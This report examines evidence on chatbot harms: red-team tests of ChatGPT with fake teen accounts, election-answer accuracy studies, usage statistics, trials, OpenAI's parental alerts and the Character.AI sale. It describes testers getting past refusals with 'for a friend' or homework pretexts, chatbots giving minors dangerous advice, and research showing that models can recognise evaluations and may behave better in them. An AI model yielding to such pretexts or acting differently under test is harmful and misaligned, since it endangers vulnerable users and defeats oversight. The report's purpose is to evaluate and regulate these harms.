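An investigator who poses as a 13-year-old can see what a company's age rules and filters do in practice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this with ChatGPT in 2025. Slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026) show that after 2 minutes the chatbot produced a personalized plan for getting drunk, and after 40 minutes it explained how to hide being drunk at school. The testers got past refusals by saying the information was "for a friend" or for a presentation.

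The group then tested whether a new model was safer by sending the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and its predecessor. It rated 53% of GPT-5's replies as harmful, up from 43%, but the difference is about eleven replies, which is small enough to be chance. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for the older model. This much larger difference is good evidence of a change in design, and a regulator interested in emotional dependence should give it more weight than the share of replies rated harmful.

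In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, and researchers at Stanford published a broader test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that the researchers spent four months on the test and used teen accounts where companies offered them. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) says the companies handle explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than before, but rates the overall risk to teenagers as "unacceptable". The chatbots did much worse in long conversations and when a teenager gave scattered hints of a condition such as an eating disorder or psychosis. Two companies objected that the test ignored some of their safety features. This objection is reasonable if those features are on by default, but much weaker if a parent has to find them and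 turn them on.

Like China's test questions, these prompts concentrate on risky subjects, so the 53% rate does not apply to teenagers' ordinary conversations. To estimate a rate for those, a regulator would need to know how often teenagers write such prompts, which only the company knows.

### Tests of voting advice

Voting tests are a useful comparison because election rules usually supply a correct answer. Before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave 1,500 fictitious voter profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and a chatbot from the French company Mistral (Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025)). The authority compared the chatbots' choices with those of two established online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the hard-right PVV or the left-wing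 GroenLinks-PvdA first, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025)). If the profiles had been spread evenly over the fifteen parties then in parliament, those two would have come first about 13% of the time. Some parties almost never appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025)).

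The design is strong because the authority knew which party the chatbots should have recommended to each invented voter. But the test did not measure whether the recommendations changed votes. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots rarely recommended, won the most votes eight days after the authority published its warning. The chatbots may still have reduced support for D66 somewhat, but the authority had no way to tell.

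The largest test of AI answers about the 2026 US midterms covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which makes them more realistic than questions an expert might invent. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The share was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

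Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, NPR reported in November 2026. Programmers use this interface to send prompts straight to a model, without some of the instructions and filters in the consumer app. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web. Meta made a similar objection in 2024, when it called another election test "meaningless" because it did not mirror normal use, PBS reported in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*.

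A chatbot's answers can depend on the interface used to test it. In 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported that ChatGPT, when asked where to vote in a Philadelphia zip code, pointed to an official government website. An earlier test through the developer interface had produced vote.org, which is not an official source. Regulators should therefore test the product that consumers use. If they need the developer interface to send thousands of prompts, they can repeat a few hundred on the website and publish both error rates. A company that still objects should have to show which safeguard was missing from the test and what difference it makes.

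How testers define failure affects the result at least as much. Of the October answers about voting logistics, 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step, less than half the share that contained any wrong or outdated fact. In another study, Forum AI found that 90% of chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

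Chatbots are also more likely to make a mistake in a longer answer. If each fact is right 98% of the time, a voter guide with 30 facts is entirely right only about 55% of the time. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. One guide listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and 48% of the time the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. Local rules vary between states and often between counties (ISD, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026), so testers need a separate answer key for each place.

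### Company usage data

Scripted tests cannot show how many people are at risk. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates from real conversations in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. At the time, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
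| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure, because it also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, refined them with clinicians and used them to classify messages. It counted emotional reliance as a concern when a user's attachment to the chatbot seemed to come at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. More than 170 clinicians helped with the project. When they graded whether the model's replies were acceptable, they agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

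OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the estimates considerably. If 1,000 of every million users show signs of psychosis, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 real cases and 999 false ones. The company would report a rate of 0.19%, nearly double the true rate of 0.1%, even though the classifier is right 99.9% of the time. Outsiders cannot correct for this unless the company publishes its error rates.

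Like Altman's estimate of weekly deaths, these figures do not show what ChatGPT caused. In a 2023 US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A weekly count of conversations and a yearly survey are not directly comparable, but the survey does rule out treating all 1.2 million people as ChatGPT's victims. The estimate does show the scale of the company's responsibility. Bad replies to 1% of those users would affect 12,000 people a week.

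In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used software to examine about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a persecution story, in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more favorably than others, so a company cannot use satisfaction scores to measure safety. The researchers measured potential for harm from the text alone and did not know what users did afterwards.

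Usage data can also help estimate how many conversations an error found in testing would affect. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week found that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. If each of these had contained one question about voting logistics, and Claude had answered a third of those questions wrongly, the errors would have affected about 1 in 600 American conversations. The real share must be lower, since many of the election conversations were about candidates or results. Anthropic also reported that 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules. That is at most about five conversations in a sample of this size, so the true rate could easily be twice as high or half as high.

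Survey results often differ widely from company data, usually because the two count different things. Wei (2025), a psychiatrist, told a House subcommittee that in recent surveys roughly 25% to 50% of people used AI models for mental health. OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Both can be true, because someone who confides in a chatbot once a month and uses it for work every day counts as a full user in the survey but adds very little to the share of personal messages. The research organization RAND surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026). RAND did not ask them to distinguish therapy apps from general chatbots.

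### Trials with real users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports the best-known randomized trial of a general chatbot. In the trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which differed in the mode of communication (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and the type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject the participant chose). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

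Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Voice seemed to help more than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Across the groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end.

News reports concentrated on that last result, the part of the study that randomization does not support. The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a few minutes a day, so lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, whereas Adam Raine, by his parents' account, was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

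Kirk and colleagues ran larger trials, with 3,532 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, then assigned people to different versions. Over four weeks, people who used the relationship-seeking versions enjoyed them less and less but showed growing signs of attachment. The month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. Because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behavior, these results are much better evidence that a design choice causes attachment. A regulator could use them to question a companion app's design, although attachment after a month falls short of injury.

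A four-week trial with 981 people in a group is too small to measure deaths. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so researchers would expect about one suicide per group in every hundred such trials if participants were at average risk. To have a good chance of detecting a 20% increase in the suicide rate, they would need to follow about three million people in each group for a full year. They would also have an ethical duty to intervene when a participant was in danger, which would change the result they were trying to measure.

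Trials therefore have to measure more common outcomes, such as loneliness, sleep or suicidal thoughts. Frontier AI developers could run the largest trials, as A/B tests of the kind the FTC asked about in 2025. If one version of the chatbot led to fewer messages about suicide over the following month, the company would still have to check that distressed users had not stopped using the product.

### Correlation and causation

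Population studies include far more people than trials do, but researchers cannot control who uses a chatbot. Perlis and colleagues surveyed about 21,000 American adults for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). People who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms, after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and income. AI use might worsen depression, or depressed people might turn to AI for company. Something else, such as losing a job, might also cause both. Statisticians call this confounding, and adjustment accounts only for the factors that researchers have measured.

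Knowing which came first helps a little. If people became depressed only after they started using a chatbot heavily, depression cannot have caused the early use, but something else could have caused both. The Raine case has this difficulty, since Adam's use and his flagged messages rose together.

Medical records can reveal cases that surveys miss. In 2026, Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University reported that they had searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is 0.07% of the patients, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often the harm occurs. Psychiatrists rarely asked about chatbots, so many cases probably went unrecorded, and in the recorded cases the delusions might have worsened without chatbots.

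Individual cases are also misleading once a product is very common. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Roughly 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If they used chatbots at the same rate as other adults, about 24,000 of them would have used one even if chatbots had no effect. A list of victims who used ChatGPT therefore proves little by itself. Researchers would need evidence that chatbot users die by suicide at a higher rate than similar people who do not use chatbots.

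Even a proven effect on the population may not decide one family's lawsuit. Suppose a perfect study found that heavy use of a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 20%. Of every 120 heavy users who died by suicide, 100 would have done so anyway, so the chance that the chatbot made the difference in a given case would be about 17%. The chance passes 50% only when the product more than doubles the risk, and some American courts use that doubling as a benchmark for "more likely than not". But if six million people used the chatbot heavily and normally died by suicide at the national rate, a 20% increase would mean about 170 extra deaths a year, which would justify action by a regulator even if nobody could identify which deaths they were.

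Regulators' interventions could provide better evidence. In November 2025, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Researchers with access to hospital records could therefore compare 17-year-olds, who lost the feature, with 18-year-olds, who kept it and are otherwise very similar. But if only 5% of 17-year-olds had been using the app, a product that doubled its users' risk would have raised the whole group's rate by only 5%. The study would work much better if the company identified which patients had been users, which would require the patients' consent or strong privacy protections.

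### How many clean conversations are enough

If testers hold 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no dangerous replies, the true failure rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%. This bound is the rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely. If the true rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

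| Conversations with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

To show that its chatbot fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a company needs to test about 300,000 conversations without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000. At a billion conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day. The actual number could be much lower, because the test only gives an upper limit on the rate.

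Showing improvement takes even more data. Testers would need about 2.4 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had cut the failure rate from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. People could not read that many transcripts, so software would have to grade most of them. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 safe conversations would produce about 2,400 false alarms for each version, compared with about 48 real failures before the update and 24 after it.

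The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. If testers run 10,000 scripts 30 times each and the chatbot replies almost identically each time, they have 300,000 transcripts but only about 10,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 3,300. The conversations must also resemble those in which harm is a concern. If suicidal thoughts came up in one conversation in a thousand, only about 300 of 300,000 ordinary conversations would involve them. A test that found no failures would then show only that the chatbot's failure rate in such conversations was below 1%.

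Testers can use their time much better by concentrating on dangerous situations. Three thousand conversations with simulated users in crisis, with no failures, would put the failure rate in such conversations below 1 in 1,000. A regulator could combine that result with the company's count of real crises to estimate how many users are affected by such failures. China's filing test, which requires 90% of answers to be acceptable, is designed to catch common failures and could not detect one this rare.

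### Long conversations, updates and models that recognize tests

A small risk in each reply adds up over a long conversation. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 and that rate never changes, a conversation with 200 replies has about a 2% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI has conceded that its safeguards can weaken as conversations get longer, so the true figure is probably higher.

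Long conversations are expensive to test. A test of 300,000 conversations with 200 replies each would require 60 million replies, and another AI model would have to simulate most of the users. Simulated users may give up sooner than a desperate teenager would, or write in a way no teenager would. Testers could instead take real conversations that went badly, remove identifying details, and replay them up to the moment before the failure to see what a new model does next. However, a real user talking to the new model might have taken the conversation in a different direction before that point.

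Model updates limit how long any result stays useful. Mathematica's *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* warns that researchers struggle to keep up with frequent changes to the models, and that most existing studies are small and short. A four-week trial can take a year to plan, run and publish, by which time the company may have retired the model. Answers can also change during a study. Fortune (2025) described a project that collected about 16 million answers from models about the election during the 2024 campaign and found that the traits they associated with each candidate shifted over time. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, the models associated Donald Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers cautioned that news events were not necessarily the cause.

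It helps to repeat the same tests, some of them kept secret, on every version of a chatbot. A sudden drop in the scores means that something has changed, even though the scores are a poor measure of the absolute level of harm.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The study did not measure whether models behaved better when they recognized a test, but some tests are easy to recognize, such as a crisis script that announces a job loss and then asks about tall bridges.

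A chatbot may behave well in a test only because the conversation looks like a test, so good results are less reliable than bad ones. If it gives a child dangerous advice even when the conversation looks like a test, there is no reason to expect it to be more careful with a real child. Investigators can reduce the risk of detection by using ordinary accounts with months of mundane history and by letting the danger emerge gradually. They can also compare test results with a sample of real conversations, which usually requires the company's cooperation.

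### Weighing the benefits

A count of harms cannot show whether people would be better off without a product. Without it, some users would have no one to talk to, and others would look for the same information on a worse website. Scientific American reported an emerging view that companion chatbots can help or harm depending on who uses them and how. An average effect near zero could therefore hide large benefits for some people and serious harm to others.

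The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots that clinicians built for treatment. In a 2025 trial of one, Therabot, Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Depressive symptoms fell by about half among its users, far more than in the waiting group. People who know they are getting treatment often feel better than people on a waiting list, so the trial probably overstates the effect. It is also weak evidence about ChatGPT, because staff monitored Therabot's messages and could step in.

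Evidence that general companion chatbots save lives is weaker. In a survey by Maples and colleagues (2024) of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3%, or about 30 people, said the app had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. That number is remarkable if their accounts are right, but the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died or had already quit the app. Regulators should treat these reports, like allegations in a lawsuit, as a reason to investigate further.

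To decide on a safeguard, a regulator needs to know what harm it might cause as well as what harm it prevents. For example, a chatbot used by a million distressed people might give 1,000 dangerous replies a month and persuade 20,000 users to seek help they would not otherwise have sought. A stricter filter might cut the dangerous replies to 500 a month but annoy so many people that only 14,000 seek help. Whether the filter is an improvement depends on how many of the 500 blocked replies would have led to an injury and how much the 6,000 people who no longer seek help needed it. Companies could estimate both by introducing a filter for a random half of their users and following up with volunteers from each group.

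An error rate of 13.9% is clearly too high for questions about voting deadlines. To know how much damage it does, researchers would have to test search engines and election office phone lines with the same questions for comparison, and find out how many voters check the answer before acting on it.

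## What companies say and change in response

Companies that face evidence of harm usually publish safety evidence, change the product, make voluntary commitments, or withdraw from a market or age group. Since Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company has added parental alerts, age prediction and a teen version of ChatGPT. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, barred minors from its main feature in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

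### Four kinds of response

Developers publish most of their safety evidence in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has begun adding evaluations of how its models treat users under 18 in difficult cases, including self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The frameworks mostly concern catastrophes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not emotional dependence. System cards are therefore more useful to a consumer regulator, although the company chooses the tests.

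OpenAI has tested "safety summaries", notes that carry warning signs from earlier messages into later ones. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. But a chatbot with an accurate note about a user's suicidal thoughts can still reply badly, so a regulator would also need scores for the replies.

Outsiders can check many product changes and withdrawals by opening a test account. Some withdrawals cover a whole country, as when Chub AI left Australia, and others cover an age group. A company can also hold back a product before release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The next day, OpenAI and other AI companies signed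 a voluntary accord at the White House.

### OpenAI's changes since the Raine suit

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to introduce parental controls within a month. It met that deadline and made several more changes over the following year.

| Date | OpenAI's change | Earlier official action |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | The FTC approves its chatbot study, September 10 |
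| October 27, 2025 | Results for a model retrained to handle distress | California enacts SB 243, October 13 |
| January 20, 2026 | Age prediction | Attorneys general's deadline for replies, January 16 |
| May 7, 2026 | Alerts to an adult user's trusted contact | A California court groups the ChatGPT lawsuits, earlier in 2026 |
| July 2026 | Notices to parents about violations of the violence rules | Florida sues, June 1 |
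| August 18, 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sues, June 1 |

The dates alone do not show why OpenAI acted. It released age prediction four days after the deadline set by the attorneys general, but it had announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) almost three months before they wrote their letter. It had also promised parental controls before the FTC approved its study.

There is better evidence that officials influenced OpenAI's parental controls. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI credited the attorneys general of California and Delaware with helping inform its approach. Both had unusual leverage because they were reviewing the company's plan to restructure its business. The Raine lawsuit probably mattered too, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the lawsuit and the attorneys general each contributed.

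### Whether parental alerts work

OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent and the teenager have both agreed to link their accounts. Its software then looks for signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. In July 2026, OpenAI also announced that it would notify linked parents whose children break its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

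Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested these alerts with a set of prompts in July and early August 2026, then repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so the institute suspected that the system depends more on a user's history than on the severity of a message.

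Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a ratio of alerts to prompts of about 0.4%. This may understate the share of emergencies the system catches, because many prompts can come from one account and a working system might send one alert for a whole series of them. New accounts triggered no alerts at all, which is more worrying.

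OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have happened before the parental controls finished activating, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Even if that is right, a parent who links accounts in the afternoon may have no protection that night, so OpenAI should tell parents how long to wait.

A second test makes both explanations less certain. In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, linked four pairs of accounts and waited at least a day before asking about suicide and self-harm. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the British and Irish parent accounts received alerts within 15 minutes, while the American and Canadian accounts received none. These results show that an account does not always need weeks of history to trigger an alert,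 but that a day's wait is not always enough. With only four pairs, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 93%, and one pair per country is too few to show that the system works better in Europe.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and helped develop the original parental controls, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). It still rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, though such ties would more naturally make a tester lenient.

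OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing how many conversations on linked accounts its software flags, how many its reviewers see, how many lead to an alert, and how quickly those alerts are sent. It would also need to estimate how many emergencies the software misses by having clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

### Age prediction

Many teenagers never link their account to a parent's, and some give a false age. OpenAI therefore estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the user's stated age and the times of day they are active. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company said it applies the safer settings when unsure. An adult mistaken for a minor can regain full access by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking company.

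OpenAI gave no error rate in that announcement. Sherwood News, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. Those minors would get the adult version. OpenAI could catch more of them by lowering the threshold for treating someone as a child, but it would then restrict more adults by mistake.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's results look much worse than 12%. Its testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. This shows that the system can fail to act on an explicit statement of age, but it does not establish an error rate for real users, because test accounts may lack the habits that identify real teenagers.

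### Replies to people in crisis

OpenAI claimed in October 2025, when it published its estimates of users in distress, that an update had reduced the replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported that the share of acceptable replies on OpenAI's tests about suicide rose from 77% to 91%. Failures therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 61%. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement of 39% to 52%, though they compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o.

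These figures are good evidence that the model improved by OpenAI's standards, but weaker evidence that it became safe, because OpenAI wrote those standards and a 9% failure rate on difficult suicide questions is still high.

Outside testers still found serious failures a year later. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the chatbot missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made. Some protections held, including its refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others got worse. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not have caused the decline.

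In its test, the Center for Countering Digital Harm judged 49 of 120 first replies (41%) harmful. Its researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the others, often claiming that the question was for homework or fiction, and the total rose to 98 (82%). OpenAI objected that the group did not apply its method consistently across AI products, which matters for ranking companies but not for deciding whether a 13-year-old can get dangerous advice from ChatGPT.

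OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company can notify to help them. OpenAI has also said it is developing evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health, which would address the weakness it conceded in August 2025.

### Character.AI after the ban on teen chats

Character Technologies once claimed that its platform was safe for children aged 13 and over. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) says that reporters for the news site Futurism found characters devoted to suicide, self-harm and eating disorder coaching that minors could reach. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 in November.

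By then the company faced lawsuits, official demands for information, and a bill from two US senators to ban companion chatbots for minors. It cited both news reports and regulators' questions when it announced its own ban, so official pressure clearly played some part. The company's ban removed a source of risk, but the company did not have to show how many children the chats had harmed, and it avoided a trial on that question by settling with several families in January 2026.

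Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. A company in Chapter 11 can keep operating while a court supervises its debts or the sale of its assets. Dupré reports that Character Technologies had large legal fees but also spent more running the service than it earned. The ban may have reduced its revenue, but the company had struggled to make a profit for years, so its bankruptcy does not show that protecting children bankrupts a chatbot maker.

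On December 2 the company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company less than three weeks old, bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, brand and AI models. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the technology. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

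### What happens to the chat records

Character.ai's $10m sale includes the accounts and chat histories of adult users. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the buyer's opening bid depended on a court order letting it take the chats without asking users again, and the company's existing privacy promises were to end when the sale closed. Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data broker and says users need their histories to keep using the app.

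Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on the handling of user data, but the draft contract for the sale of Character.ai included none of them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The court has appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to review the sale, and the judge can still add conditions to the order approving it.

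Accounts differ on whether the sale includes children's data. Dupré reports that it covers about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. The company announced the same day that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The company's statement is probably more reliable because it describes the final deal, but some data from minors could still be sold. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult may still be counted as an adult, and someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 may be 18 by now. The judge could fix the second problem by excluding every message that a user wrote before turning 18.

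Families, states and researchers may need the records as evidence of what the chatbots told children, so deleting them all would protect privacy but destroy that evidence. A court could instead have an independent custodian keep children's chats under seal and release them only for a lawsuit, an investigation or approved research. The company is also seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with claims over past injuries could then have to seek payment from what remains of the bankrupt company, while a new owner runs the same app.

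### What evidence US law requires behind "safe" or "tested"

The FTC's substantiation rule requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company without that basis breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true. The amount of evidence needed depends on the kind of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining proof, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

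A company that advertises a product as "tested" must have run at least the tests that customers would reasonably think it ran. For health and safety claims, the FTC usually expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which means objective work by qualified people using methods their field accepts. A company that calls a product "safe" needs evidence for the level of safety a reasonable customer would understand from the whole advertisement, although the word alone does not mean that nothing can ever go wrong.

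The FTC's case against Workado, which makes an AI-text detector, shows that a company can test its product and still lack evidence for what it advertises. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that Workado told customers the detector was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts, when the model had been built to classify academic writing. A chatbot maker would make the same mistake if it tested only short conversations and then advertised safety in long ones.

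The rule is mainly for public authorities to enforce. In California, for example, prosecutors can demand a company's evidence for its advertising, while private plaintiffs have to prove that the advertising is false or misleading. The Raines therefore could not win a false advertising claim merely by showing that OpenAI had no evidence for its statements.

### Applying the rule to parental alerts

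When it launched parental controls in 2025, OpenAI wrote, "If there are signs of acute distress, we will contact parents". A parent could reasonably take this to mean that OpenAI will usually alert them if their child tells ChatGPT about wanting to die. The statement is specific enough to test, and it is material, since a parent may let a child use ChatGPT because of it.

OpenAI qualified its promise to alert parents, warning that no system is perfect and that it might sometimes raise a false alarm. The warning did not mention missed emergencies, which are the danger for a parent who relies on the alerts. In 2026 the company promised notifications only "in limited high-risk situations". That wording is easier to defend, but it tells parents less about when to expect an alert.

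To support the 2025 promise, OpenAI would have needed to test the whole process before launch. If the software caught 90% of emergencies, reviewers correctly escalated 90% of those, and 90% of the alerts reached a parent in time, parents would learn of only about 73% of emergencies in time. Testing the software alone would therefore overstate the protection. OpenAI should also have tested new accounts, because many parents would assume the alerts start working as soon as they link accounts.

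The outside tests give the FTC good reason to ask OpenAI for such evidence, but they do not prove that OpenAI lacked it in September 2025, because they took place a year later and used invented teenagers. Repeating the promise after October 2026 without investigating the failures would also be harder for OpenAI to defend.

Fortune (2026) quotes an OpenAI representative, O'Leary, as saying the idea of the teen version was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls". OpenAI could call this a goal. But if it used the same words in an advertisement, parents would probably read them as a claim about the product, and the company would need evidence from teenagers' accounts that aren't linked to a parent.

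### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The company signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Rugaber and colleagues report that each company promised to:

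- adopt "robust internal controls";
- work with an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work; and
- set up a committee of its board to review the internal and outside auditors' reports.

The accord also covers protection against AI models unintentionally getting into computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That was a pressing problem after the year's hacking incidents, but it has little to do with the risks to teenagers who confide in chatbots.

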